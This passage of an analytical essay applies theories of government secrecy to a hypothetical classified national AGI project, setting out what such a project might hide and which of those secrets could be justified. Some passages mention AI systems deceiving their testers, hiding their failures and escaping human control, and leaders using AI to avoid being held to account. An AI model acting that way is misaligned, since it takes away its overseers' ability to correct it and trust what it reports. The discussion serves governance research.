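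Mokrosinska's argument that citizens can authorize a policy without knowing its content seems to offer further support, but she applied it only to shallow secrets. A defender would have to show that if citizens know about a category of programs, every program in it is a shallow secret.

Section 119 probably does not tell the public enough to judge unacknowledged programs. Someone who reads a law on police informers learns what informers do and can imagine how the police might misuse them. Section 119 sets out how officials must report special access programs, but it contains hardly anything about what the programs may do. A program to build a quieter submarine and a program to test drugs on prisoners could both follow the same reporting procedure. The section also doesn't use the word "unacknowledged" or state that officials may deny that a program exists. Pozen takes his description of unacknowledged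 programs from the report of a 1997 commission on government secrecy, which most voters will not have read.

A denial can also undo the notice that the statute gives. Suppose a resident near an air base asks whether the military is testing something there, and an officer says no. She knew that hidden programs exist, but the officer has now given her reason to believe that there isn't one at the base. A refusal to answer, such as a Glomar reply, would have left her suspicion intact.

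The most reasonable view may be that approving the category means approving the programs that a supporter of the law would have expected. Most people who accept secret weapons research would expect it to include an aircraft like the F-117, and few could say in 1988 that the Air Force had exceeded what they had agreed to. They would not expect experiments on patients. But outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden program is building an aircraft or experimenting on patients. For a waived program, they depend on about a dozen legislators to find out and object.

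How much those legislators can do therefore matters more than the wording of the statute. Pozen judges the depth of waived programs by the same test he applies to Gang of Eight briefings. He thinks the simplest and most important reform of those briefings would be to let staff with security clearances attend, and the same change would help with waived programs.

The government also cannot rely on long practice to justify such a secret. Courts and lawyers sometimes treat what presidents have long done as evidence of what the Constitution allows, because Congress and the public have accepted it. Pozen replies that nobody can accept a practice they have not heard of. But he recognizes a recent tradition of Congress openly going along with waived programs. This tradition is some evidence that Congress accepts the procedure, but not that it would accept a particular program.

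### Conditions for an exception

None of these writers offers a complete test for when a deep secret is acceptable, but Pozen gives some rules of thumb in a footnote. He finds a hidden policy less objectionable if officials have clear legal authority to act in the area, there is a crisis, the policy's aims are narrow and uncontroversial, and disclosure would be very harmful. He also wants officials to acknowledge what they did as fully, broadly and quickly as possible afterwards.

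A policy with uncontroversial aims may still use shocking methods. Winning the war was about as uncontroversial an aim as the United States had in 1945, and doctors could have cited it as the reason for the plutonium injections. It would be safer to require that most people would accept both the aim and the method.

Pozen would allow the president to hide a policy from the other branches only in an extreme emergency, and never for an extended period. Rudesill's proposal that secret law should expire on set dates would put such a time limit into practice. Section 119 requires neither an emergency nor an end date, so a waived program could continue for decades in peacetime.

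**Varied keepers.** Pozen wants officials who cannot consult the public to consult Congress or, failing that, other agencies. As a last resort, they should have people within their own agency argue against the plan. Intelligence agencies have used "red teams" for this. A red team is better than nothing, but its members have the same employer as the people they criticize. Section 119 does better on this condition than on the others because the members of Congress it names come from both houses and usually both parties.

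Pozen finds a model for keeping records of secrets in the constitutional rule that each house of Congress must keep a journal, even though it may leave secret parts out of the published version. One fifth of the members present can require the journal to record how each member voted. He also thinks a register of secret documents would be useful even if only officials could read it. Someone outside a hidden program should hold a copy of its record, because the staff hiding the program could also destroy its files without anyone noticing.

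Thompson's later review and Mokrosinska's vindication both require that the public eventually learn what happened. Section 119 specifies whom officials must notify if they decide to declassify a program, but it does not require them to declassify one. It would be better to set a fixed date for disclosure and have someone who did not work on the program decide on any extension.

Gutmann and Thompson's distinction between particular and general secrets suggests a further condition. Congress could let officials hide the names of sources and targets but forbid them to hide their broader plans and goals. The government would then have to say publicly which kinds of programs it might deny having, and citizens could object to a kind of program, such as medical experiments, without knowing whether one existed.

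The National Security Archive found Pozen's search for a middle ground between full exposure and total secrecy "very troubling", though it did not explain why in detail. The objection is understandable, because most of these conditions rely on government insiders to check other insiders, and the public learns whether they did so honestly only when the files are opened.

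## Listing what a classified national AGI project would hide

As far as the public knows, no government is running a frontier project to build AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) says the same, with the same qualification. The qualification matters because a sufficiently secret project would look the same from outside as no project. Judging a national AGI project in advance therefore has to start with the proposals for one.

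### The proposals

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked for multiyear contracts with AI companies and priority access to supplies, but did not specify what the program should keep secret. A legislator who supported the idea might have wanted the Manhattan Project's budget and urgency without its secrecy, or might have assumed that all three went together.

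Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar that June in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the government to take charge of AGI by about 2027 or 2028, probably by contracting with the leading AI companies rather than nationalizing them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. His main reason for secrecy is that he thinks China could otherwise steal the companies' training methods and model weights (the numbers a system learns in training, which amount to a copy of it).

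Aschenbrenner does not want to hide the project from Congress. In a footnote he recalls how little Congress and the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and writes that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here". He suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. But his model for cooperation with allies is the Quebec Agreement, a secret 1943 pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons and not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent. Leading members of Congress did not learn of the pact until after the war. An AGI project could also keep its most important commitments secret, even if its existence were public.

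*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses secrecy at more length. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists about a government-backed project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. They want to restrict information about major decisions to a small group, because leaks could do great damage. They also want the government to commit to "as much transparency and oversight as we can", partly because democratic oversight would help it win allies against China. These aims conflict whenever overseers need information that the project would restrict to the group.

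The redactions in their report are a small example of a shallow secret. The authors replaced some passages with asterisks and randomized the length of the gaps, so readers can see that text is missing but cannot tell how much.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, and asks how to make such a project safer. Many of her proposals concern how information moves within the project. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability on a set list. The reports would go to the project's board, selected executive officials, an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team. Congress would give the board legal power to block key decisions. Staff could also raise safety concerns anonymously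 through a representative. These measures would make it harder for a manager to hide bad news, but the reports would not go to the public.

### Objections to a secret project

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer a public, civilian program modelled on Apollo. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that people adopt technologies they trust, and that nothing would make the public more suspicious of AI than secret, military development. They also think secrecy would concentrate power and would probably fail, because knowledge of modern AI methods has been spreading worldwide since 2017.

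As evidence about trust, they cite nuclear power, which lost public support even though, by their count, it caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. But they attribute this to its association with weapons and people's fear of invisible radiation, so the example shows little about secrecy. Their argument that secrecy would fail is better, though it applies more to general methods than to a particular trained model. They seem to accept this, since they want their own Apollo-style program to protect expensive models from theft. They therefore agree with Harris and Harris about guarding the weights, and disagree mainly about how closed the rest of the project should be.

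ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objects instead that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among the atomic scientists. In July 1945, for example, 70 of them signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them, but he did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Other critics reject the nuclear comparison itself. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds them useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. The historian Adam Tooze, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI Race Is Not Today's 'Manhattan Project'"), points out that AI grew out of private companies and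 the business of search and advertising. This makes an AGI project harder to hide than the bomb was, because many of the people who understand the technology work outside the government, for companies whose investors and customers would notice if they left.

Bostrom would leave AGI to government-regulated companies whose shares people around the world could buy. He expects more transparency from companies embedded in civil society than from a project run by the security state. But companies keep secrets too, and he notes that they have a reason to stay private, because stock-market disclosure rules could make them reveal sensitive information to competitors.

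### What the US government has announced

Aschenbrenner's project had not appeared by May 21, 2026, though some of his predicted dates were still to come. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that the leading AI companies had not merged and that Congress had not approved trillions of dollars. The government also had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, for such a project.

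The government does have several smaller AI programs, and their existence is public. According to Tooze, the White House has compared its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, to the Manhattan Project. On January 9, 2026, the secretary of defense issued a memorandum ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) says the memorandum has a classified annex. The annex is a shallow secret, like the framework for testing AI models.

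The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is less of an AGI project than its name suggests. Its task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* adds that it will deal with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organizations, and that it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

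The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members. Clayton and Michael oversee intelligence and military research, so they would probably have a part in any classified project. But the announcement does not task the force with building AGI.

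The name comes from a presidential order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. In the meantime, the order applied the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term. The White House presented an accord with AI companies the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with these companies over regulating them.

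The new vocabulary could make public notice less useful. A voter who reads that Congress has funded "super intelligence research" cannot tell whether the money will pay for an AGI project or for software that sorts benefit claims.

### Ten things the project might hide

A classified national AGI project would not be one secret. It could conceal any of the following, and the reasons differ from item to item:

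| What the project might hide | Reason for hiding it | Who else would gain from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence | Rivals would speed up their own projects and try to disrupt this one | Voters, most of Congress, allies |
| Budget | Spending would show how large the project is and how fast it is growing | Taxpayers and legislators |
| Sites | Saboteurs could attack them | People living nearby |
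| Model weights | Anyone with a copy could run the system | Outside researchers who want to test it |
| Training methods | Rivals could build their own system | Safety researchers and other AI companies |
| Level of capability | Rivals would know when to steal the system or sabotage it | Anyone who has to prepare for its effects |
| Goals and limits given to the system | People could look for ways around them | Everyone the system affects |
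| Safety findings | They could show an attacker how to make the system fail | The public and other developers |
| Plans for use | The targets could prepare | Congress, allies and the targets |
| Who commands it | Adversaries could bribe, threaten or impersonate those people | Voters, courts and project staff |

Most of these reasons come from Harris and Harris or from Aschenbrenner. A defender of secrecy would probably add the reasons for hiding the budget, the goals and limits, and the safety findings.

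Companies already keep their best weights and many of their training methods secret, so a government project would change less here than elsewhere on the list. A thief has to copy the weights from a computer, but a researcher can memorise a training method, so Aschenbrenner wants to monitor the staff as well as guard the machines. Most citizens could do nothing with the weights. A few outside researchers could test them for dangerous behaviour, but a foreign intelligence service could too.

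The sites' vulnerability to attack strengthens the case for hiding them. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that he could destroy a key component of a large data center for under $20,000. The center's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris recommend building far from towns, partly so that an attack would harm fewer people. But some people would still live nearby, and they would have a particular interest in knowing that a foreign military might consider the building a target.

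Congress could know the total budget and still have little control over it. To keep budget disputes from interrupting the work, Harris and Harris want "no-year funding", which lets a program keep unspent money from one year to the next. They acknowledge that Congress gives up some power by granting it.

**What the system can do.** Harris and Harris fear that China would watch for an American laboratory to get close to superintelligence, steal what it needed and then sabotage the laboratory. Publishing the project's test results would make the theft and sabotage easier to time. But other people need the same information to protect themselves. If the system could break into hospital software, for example, hospitals would want to know before somebody else built a system that could do the same.

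**Goals and limits.** The system's goals and limits are whose instructions it follows, what it tries to achieve and which orders it refuses. There is a reason to keep the exact wording of a limit secret, since someone who knew it might find a way around the limit. But citizens would have good reason to ask whether the system would help a president spy on the opposition or stay in office after losing an election. Harris and Harris worry that whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to escape democratic restraints, and such a person would have a strong motive to hide its instructions.

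Safety findings are harder to sort, because rivals might use them in different ways. A report on how to make the system ignore its limits would help an attacker, but a report that the system has started deceiving its testers might persuade a rival to slow down its own project, which could make everyone safer. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders deciding whether ambiguous safety measurements justify delaying the next round of training by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. If the measurements stayed secret, people outside the project would share the risk without knowing that anyone had considered a delay.

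Plans for use could include acts close to war. Harris and Harris want the project to carry out offensive operations against adversaries from the start, including disrupting Chinese AI projects, and they redact many of the details. Targets would gain from advance notice of a particular operation. Congress has a different interest in knowing about such operations, because China might retaliate against the whole country for ones that most legislators had never heard of.

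Nuclear command is a partial precedent for the last item. Americans know that the president alone can order a launch, which Gibbons thinks worries many of them, but they do not know the codes. Harris and Harris add that some commanders have had delegated authority to launch, and that the public often misunderstands this. An AGI project would raise more questions about command than nuclear weapons do, because a superintelligent system could do many more things than a missile can. Harris and Harris ask how many people would have to approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how the project would check that instructions to the system came from the right person.

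### What outsiders could work out anyway

A legislator should not assume that classifying the project would hide all ten items. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, including intelligence officials, hardware specialists and people at the Department of Energy, agreed that the United States could not hide the project's electricity use from its adversaries. Splitting the computers between several states would not solve this, because intelligence specialists thought the links between sites would be too easy to attack.

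Harris and Harris expect the project to need a data center that draws about a gigawatt. At that rate, it would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as 800,000 American homes. The data center would also need substations, cooling equipment and construction workers, all of which leave traces in satellite images, local records and conversations.

An outsider who learned how much power a site draws could also estimate how much computation it could put into training a model. Suppose the site draws one gigawatt and each AI chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts. The site would then have about 700,000 chips. If each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the site could do about 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days of training. This is about 24 times the threshold above which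 President Biden's 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on their models.

She would still not know how capable the system was, since a better training method can produce a better system from the same number of operations. She also could not be sure that the chips were training anything, because a company serving millions of customers might use just as much power. AI companies are building data centers of this size for ordinary business, so a classified project could hide among them, especially if it rented computers from those companies. She could then tell from power use that a large data center existed, but not who was in charge of it or what it was for.

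Spending would be another sign. Harris and Harris cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI, and they expect a national project to cost significantly more than that each year. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project's annual share of the economy would equal about $100 billion today. The entire US intelligence budget was about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024, so the government could not hide a project this expensive there, as the Army hid the bomb's cost among its other spending. The government could make the project look smaller by leaving most of the spending to private investors, who Harris and Harris think should pay for much of it.

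Purchases and shortages are more ambiguous. Harris and Harris expect China to quietly divert transformers and generators to its own data centers, and think Americans would notice only that their orders were late. They admit that buyers would probably blame ordinary demand. Similarly, if an American project bought several hundred thousand chips, other buyers might wait longer for theirs, but buyers already face longer waits during a boom.

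Staffing could also reveal the project. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly made some employees hand in their passports, and local officials reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting there. Harris and Harris take this as a sign of China's priorities. If several hundred leading American researchers left their jobs and moved to a remote site, their colleagues would certainly notice. The researchers' silence would reveal less than the physicists' silence revealed to Flyorov in 1942, because AI companies have already stopped publishing many of their best methods.

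These signs are more useful to China than to a resident near the site. China has satellites, spies and specialists who can combine a power estimate with a list of missing researchers. The resident has mainly local records and requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and Harris and Harris count both among the leaks that a remote site would help to prevent. Closing off these sources could therefore keep the resident from learning about a project that Harris and Harris say China would know about from the start.

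## Applying the tests to a classified national AGI project

Kant, Thompson and Pozen developed their tests for wars, treaties, policing and espionage. None of them discussed AGI, and they might have disputed a verdict reached by applying their ideas to an AGI project.

Much depends on whether the government admits that the project exists. Suppose Congress creates the project through a public law that states its purpose and sets out what officials may classify. Now suppose instead that the president starts the same project in secret, and officials deny it exists.

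### When the public knows about the project

Officials running an announced project might still want to hide nine other things. To pass Kant's test, they must be able to announce the policy of hiding something, which is easier than publishing the thing itself. In Luban's version of the test, resistance to the announcement counts against the policy only if people would have good reason to resist.

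The rows below are ordered roughly from information that would mainly help a thief or rival to information that would mainly lead citizens to object.

| What officials hide | Depth | Kant's test, with Luban's condition | What citizens could reasonably approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Shallow | Passes | Complete secrecy |
| Training methods | Shallow, unless a method would shock people | Passes for ordinary methods | Secrecy with outside review |
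| Sites | Shallow | Passes for weak points, fails for location | Hiding the weak points |
| Budget | Shallow if the total is public | Passes for details, fails for the total | Hiding the details |
| Level of capability | Deeper as the system outruns what people expect | Passes for a short delay | A delay with a fixed end |
| Safety findings | Deep if nobody expects the danger | Passes for attack instructions, fails for warnings | Hiding the attack instructions |
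| Plans for use | Shallow for a particular target, deep for an unexpected kind of operation | Passes for targets, fails for kinds of operation that people would rightly oppose | Hiding the targets |
| Goals and limits given to the system | Deep if they would surprise people | Fails if people would rightly oppose them | Hiding wording that would help someone evade a limit |
| Who commands it | Shallow, but citizens need the answer | Passes for codes, fails for offices | Hiding codes and personal details |

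The weights are the easiest case. Officials could announce that they keep the weights secret so that nobody can copy the system, and still protect them. Thieves might object, but they have no right to the weights, and citizens would lose very little.

Training methods are similar, except that a rule letting officials hide them should not cover whose data the project uses. Suppose the project trained its system on Americans' private medical records. Officials could truthfully call this a training method, but few citizens would have expected it, and many would have good reason to object.

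The system's goals are at the other extreme. Suppose officials instruct the system to obey the president even when a court has ruled an order unlawful. If they announced this, Congress and the courts would rightly try to stop them. If officials instead instructed the system to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, they could announce it and most people would be relieved. Officials have little reason to hide a limit that citizens would welcome, so their wish to hide one is some evidence against it. It is not proof, because publishing the exact wording might help someone trick the system, but officials could still publish the substance of each limit and withhold the wording.

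Officials could also keep their discussions of the goals private so that they can speak frankly, but that reason does not justify keeping their choice of goals private.

The project could publish which offices can give orders and still hide which engineers hold the access keys. A defender of secrecy might say that adversaries could then threaten whoever commands the system. But everyone knows who the president is, and the government protects him with guards instead of hiding his name.

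Whether to keep the system's level of capability secret is harder to judge, because thieves and hospitals would both use the information. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The project could do something similar, warning hospitals privately that its system can break into their software and telling the public on a fixed date. This only works for dangers that somebody can fix in time. If the danger were that the system had started deceiving its testers, there would be no manufacturer to warn, and waiting would mainly protect the project from criticism.

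The announced project could therefore pass the tests while keeping a great deal secret. It would fail if officials used the same classification rules to hide the system's goals, its commanders or warnings about its safety.

### The rules that would have to be public

To pass, the project would need public rules on at least these matters:

1. Which officials may order a training run, a new use of the system or a shutdown, and who can overrule them.
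2. Whose orders the system follows if the president, Congress and the courts disagree, and what it refuses to do for anyone.
3. Which kinds of operations the project may carry out, and whether it may act against people in the United States.
4. Which test results staff must report, to whom and how quickly, and when the public sees them.
5. What officials may classify and for how long, and who outside the project reviews their decisions.
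6. How the government announces a change to these rules or an unexpected interpretation of them.

Thompson's principle of second-order publicity clearly covers the last three. The first three go somewhat beyond it, since they concern what the project does as well as what it hides. They are included because of Pozen's idea of notice. A citizen who knows only that "some details of the AGI project are classified" could not expect it to spy on her member of Congress, so she could hardly have approved.

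The sixth rule would prevent a repeat of the telephone program, in which officials privately gave a public statute a new meaning. Pozen cites Kitrosser's proposal to require a president to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, whenever he changes, suspends or waives a published executive order. The same duty could apply to the project's charter. Pozen also notes that the Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of public money, which at least favours publishing the total budget.

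Rules written for companies would not be enough for a national project. Anthropic has proposed that large AI developers publish the framework under which they develop and test models. They would also publish a system card, which reports a model's abilities and risks, when they deploy a new model. A national project might never deploy its system to the public, so the duty to publish a system card might never apply, and the project would have to start reporting during training.

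The project would also need a rule about who has to justify sharing or withholding information. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that outside evaluators such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to share. The project could instead require officials to justify each piece they want to withhold. Evaluators would still have to keep the weights secret, but they would not have to justify every sentence of a warning.

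Congress would have to vote on these rules. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls Congress unprepared and wants a bipartisan commission like those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Center for American Progress favours a committee drawn from both houses to deal with the danger of AI systems doing AI research.

A commission could draft the rules, but it would be a poor overseer. Pozen considers commissions good at investigating past secrets but too slow to check officials while they are making decisions. For that kind of oversight, he prefers the legal scholar Harold Koh's proposal for a core group of legislators who meet regularly with the president and his staff. Whoever wrote the rules, citizens would have approved them only if their representatives had debated them and could have rejected them.

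### When only a few dozen people need to know

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secret development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from April 2025. He mainly imagines a company that builds AGI with the White House's knowledge. This is not quite a national project, but the secrecy would be much the same. His argument goes roughly like this:

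1. A company can use a powerful AI system internally for months before the public hears of it.
2. During that time, only a few teams, the company's leaders and some officials know what the system can do.
3. These people decide whether it is safe, mostly without outside experts, because every expert is another possible leak.
4. They will probably conclude that the system is trustworthy when it is not.
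5. Even if they are right about the system, they will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

For the first step, Kokotajlo guessed that leading companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, while using it to speed up their own research. If AI made research five times as fast, six months of secrecy would cover two and a half years of progress at the old pace. He acknowledged that a system would be difficult to hide if, for example, it had to learn from millions of customers.

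The fourth step is the least certain. Kokotajlo compares AI researchers with the engineers at SpaceX, who understood the physics well and had detailed simulations but still saw their test rockets blow up. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI system will acquire in training. Some failures would also be harder to correct than an exploding rocket, because the system might try to stop people from noticing them. These problems are a good reason to want more people checking, but they do not show that a small group will probably get the answer wrong. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his conclusions. His case for openness would still be fairly strong if the chance of a mistake were only one in ten.

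The second and third steps fit a national project even better than they fit a company. The Manhattan Project needed about half a million people, and some of them complained to their representatives. Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether an AGI system is trustworthy, and the system could do much of the research. The project would still need electricians and builders, but they would not have to know what the data center was for.

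A project with fewer keepers also has fewer people who might object publicly. Suppose each person who understands the project independently has a one in a thousand chance of going to the press in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 39 percent with 500 such people and about 4 percent with 40.

Pozen doubts that secret laws are often very deep secrets, because the government has to show them to the people who enforce them. An AI system could make that disclosure unnecessary. If a president secretly ordered a police force to spy on his opponents, many officers would have to know about the order, and any of them could refuse or talk. If an AI system did the spying, the few people who gave the order might be the only ones who knew about it. Pozen did not consider this possibility, but his reasoning implies that the system's instructions could be some of an AGI project's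 deepest secrets.

One remedy would be to build a system that refuses official instructions and alerts the public or the government if its leaders become corrupt. Kokotajlo lists the choice between such a system and one that always obeys among the questions that insiders would have to settle. A system that objects might raise false alarms or reveal things it should have kept secret. It would also be of little use if insiders could quietly train it to stop objecting, which is another reason for the public rules to cover what the system refuses to do.

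Bringing in the White House would not help much either. Kokotajlo thinks a company's leaders would want the president to know about the project, because he might shut it down if he first heard of it from a whistleblower. If he already supported it, he would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president supports a national project from the start, so by Pozen's measure of variety he should not count as an independent check.

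### Kokotajlo's disclosures and the objection from competitors

Kokotajlo does not propose publishing the weights. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and he wants outside scientists to be able to study them. His suggestions for companies include the following:

- Chief executives say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
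- Once a company's systems reach an agreed score on certain tests, it publishes its best internal results.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company still uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, an argument for why its systems are not endangering the public, and keeps it up to date.
- Employees may criticize the safety case in public without asking permission.

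He also recommends the proposals he and the policy analyst Dean Ball made in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), after California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate AI.

One objection is that these disclosures would help competitors. Rivals who see a high test score learn that a capability is possible, which helps them choose what to research and persuade investors to fund it. With access to a model, rivals could also train their own system on its answers. Some of the ten thousand researchers might misuse their access. A researcher testing whether a model will help make a weapon asks much the same questions as someone who wants the weapon, so monitors could not always tell them apart.

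Kokotajlo once agreed that openness would be harmful, because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking, whether or not Americans are told, just as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb before most of Congress did. He adds that a safety case contains little that would help anyone build AGI faster, and that project leaders are likely to exaggerate the harm disclosure would do.

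His reply is convincing about a safety case and about the Chinese government, which has a large intelligence service. It is weaker for smaller companies and countries, which cannot steal as much as a superpower can. "As hard as they can" is not fixed either, since a legislature that has seen proof of AGI may spend more than one that has heard rumours. An American law requiring every company to disclose might not change the relative positions of American companies much, but it could not make China disclose anything.

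These objections count more against some of Kokotajlo's proposals than others. An announced national project could publish a safety case with the attack instructions removed, and report test results after a fixed delay. It could start with a few hundred outside researchers instead of ten thousand, limit how many answers each could collect, and check a sample of their sessions. This would give up some of the benefit he wants, since he estimates that openness would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the search for problems. But even a few hundred independent researchers would outnumber the few dozen insiders he expects several times over.

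### Decisions that nobody can take back

Later review is a weak safeguard for an AGI project, because some of the project's decisions may be impossible to reverse. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that losing control of an AI system more powerful than humans would be irreversible, so the project might be unable to learn by trial and error. She also notes that the danger could arise during training or internal use, before anyone considers releasing the system.

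A foreign navy's forty-year lease on a harbour has a written cancellation date, but nobody knows which training run would be the last that people could safely reverse. Reviewers would therefore have to act before each large step, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants formal checkpoints where staff must show that it is safe to continue.

Reviewers get more chances to act when checkpoints are closer together. When she compared company policies in 2025, OpenAI's required tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If a national project increased it 64-fold, OpenAI's policy would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

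Warnings would also have to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This would inform the president sooner, but it would not inform Congress or the public unless the rules required that too.

A decision can also become irreversible because no one can remove the people who made it anymore. Kokotajlo imagines insiders who fear that they will be tried for their earlier reckless decisions if they share power, so they ask their AI systems how to avoid this. Mokrosinska's idea of vindication assumes that officials who broke a rule will later submit to other people's judgment. A group that controlled AGI might be able to choose who judges it or avoid judgment altogether.

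Later review would still be useful for ordinary matters, such as whether the project overpaid for chips. But the announced project would pass only if someone independent could block the training, expansion or use of the system in advance. This is stricter than the condition Thompson set for secrets in general.

### People outside the country

Second-order publicity gives citizens a say in the rules on secrecy, but most people AGI would affect are not citizens of the country building it. Bostrom calculates that a nationalized American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence. He adds that even this figure assumes the project stays under effective democratic control in the United States, which he doubts.

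Pozen holds that a government has a lesser duty to inform foreigners than to inform its own citizens, even when a secret affects the foreigners more. This is easy to accept in the case of Prime Minister X's bodyguards, but harder in the case of a farmer in Kenya who is not a target yet would suffer along with everyone else if the project lost control of its system. Pozen was discussing who can demand information, so his view does not settle whether a government may secretly impose a serious risk on people abroad.

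Kant's test is stricter here because it covers anyone whose rights an action affects. If officials announced that they would accept some risk to the whole world to get AGI first, many foreign governments would resist, some with good reason. So even the announced project might fail Kant's test for foreigners after passing Thompson's for Americans.

Publishing the rules would at least let foreign governments read them and object. The project could also promise to warn other countries about accidents that might reach them. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed to a treaty that requires such warnings for radiation, and they did not take it to require them to reveal how their reactors worked. Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholding would go further, though he admits that people in poorer countries would still have very little influence, and neither his plan nor the other measures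 would amount to consent.

### When the government denies the project

If the government denies that the project exists, nobody outside can read its rules, request its safety findings or vote against its budget. Pozen's reasoning about deep secrets implies that the denied project cannot be legitimate in the way the announced one could be. Only necessity could excuse it.

The middle column below shows whose condition each one is. The judgments in the last column apply those conditions to AGI.

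| Condition for an exception | Proposed by | How the denied project does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legal authority | Pozen | Badly, if the president acts without a law |
| A crisis | Pozen | Unclear, since a race could last for years |
| Narrow, uncontroversial aims | Pozen | Badly |
| Severe harm from disclosure | Pozen | Well for the weights, less well for the project's existence |
| Full and quick acknowledgement afterwards | Pozen | Badly, since "afterwards" may be too late |
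| Varied keepers | Pozen | Badly, unless Congress knows |
| Only particular secrets, not general ones | Gutmann and Thompson | Badly, since the whole policy is hidden |

Pozen found that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld broad congressional inquiries into what the executive does and, as of 2010, had never recognized a presidential power of secrecy that Congress could not override. A president who hid an AGI project from Congress would therefore be on weak legal ground.

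The project's aims are also controversial. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The poll did not cover a government project, and some people who distrust companies might trust the government more. But officials who know these figures could hardly assume that the public would agree to a secret race to build AGI.

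Defenders of the denied project could still make a serious argument from the race with China. Whoever builds AGI first may gain a lasting military advantage. If a dictatorship wins, its rivals may never recover, so irreversibility is a reason to win the race as well as a reason for caution. An announcement might lead the dictatorship to start a crash program or attack the project's data centers. Its spies may already suspect the truth, but governments sometimes find it easier to ignore a rival's secret program than an announced one, because an announcement creates pressure to respond. Defenders could conclude that a few years of denial would do much less harm than losing the race, since a democracy can restore its ordinary procedures after winning but not after losing.

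Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that it is essential to stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world. But she wants the project's leaders to stay open to the possibility that racing is not a workable way to stop them.

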